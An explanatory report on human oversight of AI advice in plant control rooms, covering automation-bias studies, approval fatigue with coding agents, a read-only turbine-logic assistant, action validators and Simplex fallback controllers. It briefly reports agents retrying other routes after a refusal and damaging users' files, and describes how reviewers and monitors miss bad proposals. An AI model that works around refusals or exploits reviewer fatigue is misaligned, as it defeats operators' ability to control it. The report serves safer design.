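Explanations seem to make people agree with advice more often without helping them tell whether it is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. They overrode 40.0 percent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

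Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1, and paid them a bonus for correctly judging whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, much like an operator who has no time to work out a diagnosis. The right-hand column below is derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

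| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

Showing participants the full reasoning or the one-sided argument led them to accept many more right answers but did not help them catch wrong ones. Participants who saw arguments on both sides caught the largest share of wrong answers, but still accepted nearly half of them. Each group had only 25 people and about 100 wrong answers, so differences of five or six points could easily be due to chance.

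Other ways of presenting an answer can make people more critical. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people relied less on a model that expressed uncertainty in the first person, and rejected more wrong answers when they could see sources. The same research found that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that findings conflict on how explanations affect reliance. This is not surprising, because some explanations expose an error and others hide it.

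### Professionals given wrong advice

Most people in these experiments were not experts in the task. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

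NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the other physicians. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

Some of the difference may have a cause other than automation bias. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, and a physician who spotted every planted error would still have had to solve those three cases alone. p(1 − d) has the same limitation because it counts a rejected proposal as a success. An operator who rejects the 75 °C setpoint avoids wasting time on it, but someone still has to cut the feed.

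In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered each dermatology question alone before seeing any advice, which made it possible to distinguish advice that caused errors from advice that failed to correct them. The physicians then read a language-model assistant's answer, judged whether its cited sources supported it, and could change their own answers. The assistant clearly helped overall, with accuracy rising from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

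In 48 of the decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the assistant's, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers appeared supported, so the questions with persuasive sources may also have been the confusing ones.

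The physicians had reason to trust the citations, because the assistant was right 92.9 percent of the time when a source supported its answer and 65.8 percent when none did. A misleading source is persuasive because sources are usually good evidence. At the reactor, the agent could cite a genuine page of the operating manual that recommends more cooling when the temperature is high. That advice would be correct only if the cooling valve could still open further.

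Programmers who work with coding agents face a similar review task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

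Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. These times include writing and testing, so they do not translate directly to a control room, but a ten-minute review is too slow when the interlock acts in six. Programming skill appeared to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds for operators, a plant would gain more from teaching them the process than from teaching them about AI.

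An obvious failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Although the second figure comes from only six people, it casts doubt on the idea that an occasional alarming mistake will keep operators alert.

People's accounts of how they check AI output may not show whether they catch mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants' confidence was of little use in judging whether they had caught a defect, but that their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative.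 Participants who caught one hidden defect and missed another generally rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught.

### Warnings

The simplest remedy is a standing notice that the model can be wrong. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such notices in a randomised trial on clinical decisions and found that they did not work. A plausible reason is that a general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help the reader decide which ones to check.

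A warning about a particular answer appears to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a score produced by three language models from different families. This group's diagnostic reasoning was 7.6 points better (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

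The trial gave both cues together, so it does not show how much the traffic light contributed. Operators could also over-trust the light as well as the advice. If all three scoring models share an error in the advice, the light will still be green.

### Approving one action after another

An agent that works in many steps may ask for approval dozens of times in a session. People then tend to stop reading the requests, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, two companies that sell agents, regard it as a core vulnerability of approval prompts.

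In October 2026, the news article *Человек, контролирующий ИИ?* ("The person controlling the AI?"; Antipov, 2026) reported a warning that people supervising agents may end up merely clicking "Allow". The article was based on *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that combines earlier research on automation with reports from software developers. It argues that using agents degrades the abilities needed to oversee them. For each request, a reviewer has to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the next step could cause, while text arrives faster than anyone can read it. Antipov correctly says that the researchers ran no experiment, so their paper gives a reason to measure approval fatigue but does not measure it.

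Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people refuse dangerous requests from a coding agent. The company paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

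Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing approval requests with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, and they might have read more carefully on a real project. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, though the testers who reached 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with.

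In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are safe. Users reject 39 percent of the whole plans the agent presents. Some of them may want a different result, but the contrast suggests that people review a proposal when it is large enough to have a recognisable purpose. An operator might likewise think more about a complete recovery plan for the reactor than about a dozen requests to approve its separate steps.

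Requests for approval can also leave out information the reviewer needs to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to change the feed setpoint from 10 to 7 has the same defect if it doesn't show the effect on the tank upstream.

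*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. It also notes that agents usually look for another way to reach the goal after a refusal. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of unsafe proposals and the agent makes three unsafe attempts at the same goal. If the reviewer judges each attempt independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. A reviewer who remembers the earlier refusals should do better, but after a shift change the new operator may not know about them.

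Some users supervise agents by interrupting them rather than approving each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its requests less closely. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. Relying on interruption is sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, but it suits a reactor less well because minutes pass before an operator sees the effect of a wrong setpoint.

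### Studies in control rooms

Experiments on AI support for control rooms have been fairly encouraging, but the available ones tested AI other than language models, and most participants were students. The AI system that Amazu and colleagues tested at a simulated formaldehyde plant, described earlier, helped participants with simple faults but did not clearly help them in an alarm flood. The participants were 25 years old on average.

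Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used the same simulator with 47 participants. Their support system combined an influence diagram, which calculates the best choice from expert knowledge and probabilities, with reinforcement learning, in which software learns control actions by trial and error. The researchers report lower perceived workload and better situation awareness with the system. The two papers come from one project and may share participants, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies.

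Abbas and colleagues summarise a nuclear experiment that tested 32 graduate students with a system to help them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The students made 25 percent fewer errors and took 25 percent less time to decide. Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator experiment, described earlier, used licensed crews, but its automation carried out fixed procedures and kept working correctly.

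These experiments mainly show what support can do when its advice is good. They do not show how often operators would catch bad advice, and no published experiment appears to have tested licensed operators with planted errors in a language model's advice.

Trials in working control rooms could also miss the problem. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a plan to let operators of a particle detector at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. These marks are useful for collecting the errors that operators notice, but an operator who believes a wrong suggestion will mark it as correct, making the assistant look more accurate than it is. Someone would have to compare the marks with what had actually gone wrong to find those errors.

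### What carries over to a plant

The most transferable finding is that people often accept plausible but wrong output and feel confident about it. Studies have found this among physicians, programmers and members of the public, with different tasks and models, and it agrees with older research on automation bias. The evidence is also fairly consistent that explanations increase people's agreement with a model more than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, though most of this evidence comes from people who could not easily check the facts.

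The detection rates do not apply to plant operators, because an operator can look up the valve position in seconds, while a physician has no display that shows the correct diagnosis. Operators should therefore catch more misread plant states than wrong causes or invented connections, if they think to check. They also work in crews, and a colleague who has not read the agent's explanation may notice what it left out.

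The kind of approval fatigue that coders experience is probably less of a threat in routine plant operation. The earlier illustrative plant received 2,000 recommendations a year, or about three per twelve-hour shift. The rarity of errors is a bigger concern. If 0.5 percent of the recommendations were hazardous and five crews shared the work, each crew would see about two hazardous recommendations a year among 400. An alarm flood could combine both problems, because operators would receive many requests within a few minutes from an agent that had been right for months.

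It is similarly uncertain whether the benefits would carry over to plant operators. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected nearly five errors for every correct answer they gave up, and an operator might gain as much from a good agent. But the physicians had formed their own view of every question before they saw the advice, and an operator in a hurry may not do so.

A simulator study could settle much of this. Researchers could plant a single error late in a long series of good advice, as Anthropic did with its testers. This would keep errors rare without requiring thousands of proposals to observe a few of them, but each crew would supply only one observation. Thirty licensed crews would be enough to tell a detection rate of 80 percent from one of 30 percent, but not from one of 70 percent.

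## Limiting the model to interpreting and explaining

Operators can check a valve position on the console, but a plant can go further by having ordinary software look up such facts and using the language model only to interpret questions and explain the results. Fu and Gabriel built their assistant for gas power plants this way after abandoning two designs that gave the model more to do. They work for GE Vernova, which makes the controllers at these plants, so this is a supplier's account, but it includes measurements of both earlier designs.

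### How the assistant answers a question

The assistant helps engineers trace an alarm or trip back through the control logic. An engineer starts from the signal that shut the turbine down, finds the block that produced it, then finds the signals that feed that block, and so on. The software used to write the control logic can export these connections as a table, so nobody has to infer them. Each row describes one input or output of one block, and the table for a single gas-turbine controller has 168,220 rows.

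A program turns the table into a graph, a network of items joined by links. Most items are function blocks and the signals that run between them. Each input row becomes a link from a signal to a block, and each output row becomes a link from a block to a signal. The seven controllers at one site produce a graph of 221,406 items, which a laptop can build in under 30 seconds. When the control logic changes, the system builds a new version of the graph from a new export, so an answer does not mix old and new logic.

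A question such as "What signals and conditions produce L86CBPS_F_A?" then goes through four stages:

1. Classification. Fixed rules look for phrases such as "what drives" or "path between". If no rule applies, the language model picks one of eight permitted operations or marks the question as unsupported.
2. Name resolution. Software looks for the signal or block in the graph.
3. Retrieval. A query that the developers wrote in advance collects the relevant blocks, signals and links.
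4. Explanation. The language model receives this evidence and writes an answer. It cannot alter the graph that the user sees with the answer.

Four of the operations look up a block, a signal, a signal's sources or its destinations. The others trace what is upstream or downstream of an item, the path between two items, or the network around an item.

An upstream trace collects everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on, until it reaches ten links or 150 items. Going from one signal back to the previous one takes two links, so ten links reach back only five blocks. The software records when a trace has stopped early, but an engineer who overlooks that record could wrongly conclude that a cause six blocks back does not exist.

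### The two designs that came first

Engineers usually exchange the control logic as a PDF printout, which runs to 6,979 pages for one controller. The first prototype gave each page to Qwen 3.5, a vision-language model that reads images as well as text, and assembled a graph from the results. Individual pages looked plausible, but across the whole document only 51 percent of the connections the model reported existed in the controller. It got 36 percent of the equations exactly right, compared with 75 percent in a sample of 100 pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on the sample, where 24 percent of the connections it reported existed and 4 percent of its equations were correct.

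A graph with that many false connections is almost useless for tracing. If the errors were independent, the probability that all six links in a six-link path were real would be 0.51⁶, or less than 2 percent. The model also dropped "not" signs from equations, which can turn "the turbine trips only if B is false" into its opposite.

The printout caused some of the problems. About 65 percent of its pages were not diagrams, but the model reported blocks and signals on them anyway. Printed labels did not always match the controller's internal names, and because the model read one page at a time, it missed connections that continued on another. The team asked controls engineers about the source only after this failure, and learned that the table existed. A program can load the table in under ten seconds, whereas the vision model took 3.1 hours on four powerful processors.

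Newer vision models would probably read the pages better, but a plant has little reason to use one on a picture of data it already has as a file. Fu and Gabriel recommend looking for the original source before choosing a model, and they extend this advice to piping diagrams. A vision model is still useful where no such file exists.

The second prototype had the correct graph but let a language-model agent decide which queries to run, in what order, and when to stop. Fu and Gabriel compared it with the fixed plans on 40 questions, asking each three times. Both used the same graph and language model, a smaller version of Qwen 3.5 that can run on one server inside the plant.

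| | Agent plans the retrieval | Fixed plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness score | 85% | 94% |
| Overlap between repeated runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| Average trips to the database per question | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Median response time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |

The overlap is the number of items both runs retrieved, divided by the number that at least one run retrieved. If each run retrieves 20 items and 15 are the same, the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. An engineer who asked the agent the same question twice could therefore get noticeably different evidence. The agent made from 0 to 31 queries, and when it made none, it answered without looking at the control logic.

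The gap in correctness is less certain than the gap in consistency. A language model graded the answers against reference texts that another program generated, and no engineer checked the grades independently. The questions came from eight templates built around the supported operations, and all of them concerned the surroundings of a single alarm, so the fixed system had a suitable plan for every question, which favoured it. The agent might also have done better with a stronger model.

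A faulty plan would retrieve the same wrong items every time, so the evidence can be wrong even when the overlap is 1.0. But a repeatable fault is much easier to find and repair than an intermittent one.

### A bleed valve that apparently did not move

Fu and Gabriel illustrate the system with a replay of a turbine trip from October 2025. The trip involved a compressor bleed valve, which lets air out of the turbine's compressor. Combined Cycle Journal's *TURBINE TIP 12* explains that on some turbines these valves release air during startup and shutdown. If the air cannot escape while the turbine slows down, flow through the compressor can break down and cause severe damage, according to *Bleed valve functioning*, a discussion on an engineers' forum. GE's *Stainless steel compressor bleed valves* acknowledges that the valves are also a common cause of trips.

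The signal L86CBPS_F_A means that the valve's measured position disagrees with the commanded one. Tracing upstream, the assistant passed through two blocks and reached a third, RUNG_29, which contains the equation

(A + D) · ~B · C

Here + means "or", · means "and", and ~ means "not". A is true when the valve's position deviates from the command, while B and C are conditions elsewhere in the turbine. D is the block's own output, which the logic feeds back as an input. Once A makes the output true, D keeps it true even if the valve catches up and A becomes false. The output clears only when B becomes true or C becomes false.

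This trace shows which conditions can produce the signal, but not which one produced it in October. A separate program checked the historian for the cause and found that the command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97. The difference of about 57 points identifies the position deviation, A, as the condition that occurred.

| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
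| A position deviation can trip the turbine through RUNG_29 | Control logic |
| The command fell from 100 to 40 | Measurements |
| The reported position stayed near 97 | Measurements |
| What the equation and signal names mean in plain English | The language model |
| Why the valve failed to follow the command | An engineer's investigation |

Fu and Gabriel conclude that the valve did not move before the trip. The record shows only that the position signal did not change, and a stuck sensor could have produced the same record. According to the engineers' forum, the switches that report a bleed valve's position do fail. The engineers still had better evidence than the crew at Three Mile Island, who saw only an indication of the command sent to their valve. The engineers could also check the turbine's power output, which, according to Combined Cycle Journal, drops when a bleed valve sticks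 open during operation.

The fourth row of the table is the least reliable. Fu and Gabriel print the model's answer, which interprets the equation correctly but describes signals such as TNK14HS2_SEL and TNK14HR1 as "tank level and pressure indicators". In GE's turbine controls, names beginning with TNK normally belong to speed settings, where TN means turbine speed and K means a constant. The answer also calls condition C, L14HT, a "high-temperature condition". Its name follows the same pattern as L14HS, which the answer correctly treats as a speed condition, so L14HT is almost certainly another speed threshold. Fu and Gabriel do not comment on either mistake.

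If C is a speed threshold, the equation makes physical sense, because the protection would be active when the turbine is turning but has not reached its operating speed, which is when it needs the bleed valves. An engineer who believed the printed answer might instead look for an overheated part or a problem in a tank. The software had retrieved the right signals, but the model misinterpreted some of them.

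### When the assistant should not answer

Names also cause problems at the lookup stage. In one controller, more than 150 blocks are called RUNG_1. If the software silently chose one, it could accurately describe the wrong block, and the retrieved evidence would appear to support the answer. The assistant instead lists the matching blocks and their locations for the user to choose from. If a name is not in the graph, the assistant reports that it found nothing. This check would stop a question about an invented standby pump before the model could write a convincing description of it.

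The assistant can also abstain when a question fits none of the eight operations. An operator who asks "Should I lower the setpoint to 75 °C?" wants a decision, which a trace of the control logic cannot provide. If the assistant forced the question into the nearest operation, it would return true facts that do not answer it. The benchmark does not show how reliably the assistant abstains, because all 40 questions were ones it could handle.

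A mistake in classifying the question is harder to notice. Suppose an engineer asks what a signal affects, and the model chooses the operation that finds what affects the signal. The retrieval will run without error but return the answer to the opposite question. The arrows in the displayed graph would show the mistake if the engineer looked at them.

Because the assistant has read-only access, these errors cannot move a valve unless a person acts on them. We don't know whether people catch them. The plants' policies prevent usage data from leaving the sites, and Fu and Gabriel do not report whether the assistant affects response times or plant availability. Their only field evidence is the replayed trip.

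Showing the graph with the answer should make checking easier, since the graph does not come from the model that wrote the answer. But in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up correct answers more often when a source appeared to support the assistant's wrong one. An accurate graph could similarly make the sentence about tank levels more believable.

### Retrieval in other industrial projects

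Most industrial projects of this kind retrieve passages from documents instead of links from a graph. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Filomeno and colleagues (2026) studied this as a way for operators to find the right procedure in long technical manuals. They concluded that it can help operators respond quickly to a failure, but that someone needs to cross-check the recommendations before acting on them. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (2026) describes similar work on older maintenance systems, which Ontario Power Generation has supported.

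A model can be given the right passage and still answer incorrectly. *Shall be machined* (Garigliotti, Johansen and colleagues, 2026), a study in which the energy company Equinor took part, gives an example from the energy industry. A worker asks what they "should" do with forged piston surfaces. The company's rules state that such surfaces "shall be machined", which is a requirement. A model with this passage in its prompt may reply that the surfaces "should be machined", which in the same rules is only a recommendation. The worker's wording probably prompts the change, and few readers would notice it.

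Garigliotti and colleagues tested models on 60 cases from the company's rules, annotated by specialists, and found that models tend to go along with persuasive statements in the prompt. Retrieval relies on this tendency, because it lets a rule in the prompt override what the model learned in training. But it also lets a mistaken assumption in the question override the rule. Displaying the rule's original sentence beside the answer would let the worker see the "shall".

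In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) report that a model at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, interpreted abbreviations such as MAT (mixed air temperature) differently from one session to the next, so its diagnoses often referred to the wrong component. They tested five changes to the prompt or procedure, running each 100 times, and had GPT-5 judge whether the new answer was better than the model's ordinary one.

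Adding a structured register of the equipment's data produced a better answer in all 100 runs, and adding a glossary did so in 77. Another method, which resembles Fu and Gabriel's division of labour, made the model extract the facts before writing the answer. It produced a better answer in only 34 of its 100 runs, although a revised version did so in eight of ten. The important difference from Fu and Gabriel's approach may be that the model still extracted the facts. Splitting a job into stages helps less if the model can invent or omit facts while extracting them.

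These results are only a rough guide, because GPT-5 both wrote and judged the answers, and each method had one fixed task. Freeman and colleagues say that a better verdict does not establish that an answer is correct. A judge might prefer an answer with equipment data simply because it is more specific. They suggest testing whether a specialist could trace an answer's main claims to the material in the prompt or to independently verifiable facts. The equation in the bleed valve answer passes this test, but the tank levels do not. A glossary of signal names would probably have prevented that mistake.

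Confidential data limits the choice of model. *Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* (2026), from the Finnish research centre VTT, describes a move from online models to offline ones. An offline model can work where plant data must not leave the site, but it has to fit on local computers and is usually weaker than the best online models. Reliable retrieval is more valuable for a smaller model because the model itself contains less knowledge. The VTT work aims to show how existing safeguards fit into industrial systems, so it is better evidence that such designs are feasible than that they improve operators' decisions. It also warns that hallucinations can erode operators' trust. That would be a problem if operators began to ignore good advice, though some loss of trust is reasonable when the advice is often wrong.

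Retrieving passages works less well when the answer depends on how several pieces of equipment are connected. *From Detection to Action* (2026) makes this point about fault recovery, which may require following links between equipment, interlocks and operating modes. At the fouled reactor, one document might describe how to cut the feed and another the limits of the upstream tank. A search for "high reactor temperature" could easily find the first and miss the second, but a graph that included both would connect them through the feed line.

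### What fixed operations give up

The main objection to fixed operations is that they remove the flexibility that makes agents attractive. Plants want agents most for faults that no rule anticipates, and these can't all be planned for in advance. *From Detection to Action* notes that in such conditions operators have to interpret noisy and incomplete evidence.

The objection is only partly right, because engineers often ask the same questions about an unfamiliar fault as about a familiar one. An engineer who has never seen a particular trip will still want to know what could have produced the signal and what else it affects. Fixed operations can answer these questions in seconds, and the engineer decides what to ask next. This leaves the reasoning to a person, who needs time and skill to do it. Engineers investigating a trip usually have the time, but an operator with six minutes before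 an interlock acts may not.

An engineer cannot answer some questions with any combination of the eight operations. Control logic contains no record of deposits on a reactor wall, so no trace could find the fouling. The developers could add an operation that plots the cooling valve's position over the past two months, which would make the fouling fairly obvious. But they would have to think of it beforehand, perhaps by studying the questions the assistant had declined.

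The benchmark scores give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose engineers ask 100 questions, 80 of which fit the permitted operations, and treat the scores as the shares of answers that are right. Fixed plans would give about 75 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and would decline 20 questions. An agent that did as well on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones would give 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth one point and a wrong one costs k points, the fixed plans do better when

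75 − 5k > 85 − 15k

which means when k is greater than 1. If only 50 of the questions fit the operations, k has to be more than about 3. The agent would probably do worse on unfamiliar questions, which would lower both thresholds.

In the minutes after an alarm, wasted time does so much harm that k may well be above 3. After a trip, k is lower because engineers have time to check an answer. Giving an agent more freedom is therefore easier to justify for investigating a trip than for advising during the fault.

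A plant could also combine the two by sending declined questions to an agent and labelling its answers as less reliable. Fu and Gabriel accept that agents are still appropriate when developers cannot list the necessary steps in advance. Choosing a recovery for the fouled reactor is that kind of problem. An agent that proposes a recovery needs a separate check on the action itself, because correct facts about the valve can still lead to a bad setpoint.

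## Checking proposed actions before they reach the plant

Designers who want agents to propose recoveries can put a validator between the language model and the control system. This component accepts or rejects each proposed action before it takes effect. If it works, the model can be wrong fairly often without affecting the plant.

### The propose-and-validate loop

Vyas and colleagues describe the design as a loop with three steps. The subscript t marks the moment of the decision:

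1. Build a prompt: p_t = Φ(x_t, f_t, R(K, x_t, f_t), h_t)
2. Propose an action: â_t ~ π_θ(· | p_t), with â_t in A
3. Validate it: z_t = V(x_t, â_t, K, M)

| Symbol | Meaning | At the fouled reactor |
|---|---|---|
| x_t | The state of the plant | 86 °C and rising, cooling valve 97 percent open |
| f_t | The fault that the monitoring software has detected | Fouling |
| K | A graph of facts about the plant's equipment, limits and procedures | The feed line links the upstream tank to the reactor |
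| R | The retrieval step, which selects the relevant facts from K | The permitted range of each setpoint |
| h_t | The reasons for earlier rejections | Empty on the first attempt |
| Φ, p_t | The software that assembles the prompt, and the prompt itself | All of the above as text |
| π_θ | The language model, with trained weights θ | |
| â_t | The proposed action; "~" means that the model's output is partly random | "Temperature setpoint: 75 °C" |
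| A | The set of actions the agent may propose | New setpoints for temperature, level and feed flow |
| M | A model of how the plant behaves | A digital twin of the reactor |
| V, z_t | The validator and its verdict | "Reject: cooling valve at its limit" |

If the verdict is "accept", the software applies the action. Otherwise it adds the reason for the rejection to h_t and asks the model again. At the reactor, the software would add that the cooling valve has no capacity left, and the model might then propose cutting the feed from 10 to 7 cubic metres per hour. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the software stops asking and an engineered fallback takes over, which is a response that engineers have designed in advance and that uses no language model.

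Vyas and colleagues say that explaining a rejection in detail leads to an acceptable proposal much faster than rejecting without a reason. The explanation should include the limit violated, the size of the violation and the valve or pump involved.

The action set A rules out some invalid actions before the validator has to check them. An agent that can only fill in three setpoints cannot start an invented pump, just as an agent limited to fixed query plans cannot run an invented search. The ordinary PID loops, rather than the agent, still move the valves.

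The software that carries out accepted actions needs its own safeguard against repeats. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends attaching a token to each command so that a second copy has no further effect. If the three "reduce the feed by 3" commands in the earlier example shared a token, only the first would lower the flow.

### Symbolic checks and simulation

A symbolic validator checks the proposal against a written description of the plant, which lists the equipment, the permitted operating modes and the transitions between them. The check is almost instant and always gives the same result for the same proposal. But the description contains no physics, so the validator accepts the 75 °C setpoint.

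A simulation-based validator copies the plant's current state into a digital twin, applies the action there and runs the twin forward. It accepts the action if, for example, the temperature reaches a safe value soon enough and stays there, and no valve is pushed to its limit. At 75 °C, the twin would show the cooling valve fully open and the temperature passing 92 °C about six minutes later.

Each method misses some errors that the other catches, and some errors get past both:

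| Proposal | Symbolic check | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Start the standby coolant pump | Rejects it, because there is no such pump | Has nothing to simulate |
| Lower the temperature setpoint to 75 °C | Accepts it | Rejects it, because the temperature keeps rising |
| Cut the feed to 7 and switch off the 92 °C interlock | Rejects it, because the agent may not change interlocks | Accepts it if the temperature peaks below 92 °C |
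| Cut the feed to 7 when the upstream tank is nearly full | Accepts it, unless a rule covers the tank | Accepts it, unless the twin includes the tank |

The third row is a reason to keep symbolic checks even when a good digital twin is available. A simulation can show that an action causes no problems in one predicted future, but not that the agent has permission to take it.

Engineers could also add a symbolic rule that rejects any request for more cooling when the valve is over 95 percent open. The rule would stop the 75 °C setpoint without a simulation, but somebody has to think of such a rule for every fault in advance.

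Vyas and colleagues match the validator to the type of recovery. Symbolic checks suit a choice between operating modes, such as sending liquid through a bypass, and simulation suits changes to setpoints. Many recoveries involve both decisions, so the software has to track which stage it has reached. Otherwise the agent may take a rejected setpoint to mean that it chose the wrong mode.

### A simple controller that can take over

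The idea of backing up an untrusted program with a simple, trusted one is much older than language models. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) was written for factories where people were afraid to change working software. In one of its examples, researchers had found better setpoints at a pilot plant, but the line manager rejected the new settings because the last change to the control code had stopped the whole process.

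Their solution was the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe
- a safe controller, which is simple and may do no more than bring the system to a halt
- a monitor that decides when the safe controller should take over

Sha illustrates the principle with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program sort a list, prevent it from changing any item, and check that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination always gives a correct answer, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

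A control command is harder to check, because nobody may be able to tell in advance whether it is right. Sha would allow any command that leaves the system in a state the simple controller can handle. Similarly, the Boeing 777's sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can manage.

The monitor therefore has to act before anything goes wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the safe controller, starting from that state, can keep the system within its limits from then on. The monitor usually switches to the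 safe controller a little before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable states, because the state can change between checks.

Suppose the reactor's safe controller cuts the feed to 5, and the temperature climbs another 4 °C before the cut takes effect. Since the interlock trips the reactor at 92 °C, a cut made above 88 °C is too late to prevent a trip. If the monitor checks once a minute and the temperature can rise 1 °C between checks, the monitor has to switch to the safe controller at 87 °C. The operator in the earlier example waited until 89 °C, when a feed cut could no longer prevent the trip.

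A Simplex monitor checks the state of the plant, whereas a validator only examines proposals. The monitor can therefore step in when the agent proposes nothing, perhaps because it is stuck repeating a query. Designers must also decide when the agent regains control. In a latched design, the safe controller stays in charge until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's decision to return control to the agent. This seems sensible for a language-model agent, which might otherwise resume the same faulty plan as soon as the temperature dropped.

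Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which this kind of system probably saved a life, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

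That system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had indicated that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off. Operators could similarly bypass a validator that kept blocking good actions, so its false rejections affect safety as well as production.

Yu and colleagues consider it an open question how to adapt such methods to language models, whose failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware. This concern seems fairly weak for setpoint changes, because a takeover at 87 °C works the same way whatever caused the agent's error. Hobbs and colleagues count this independence from the cause of the error among the main advantages of the approach.

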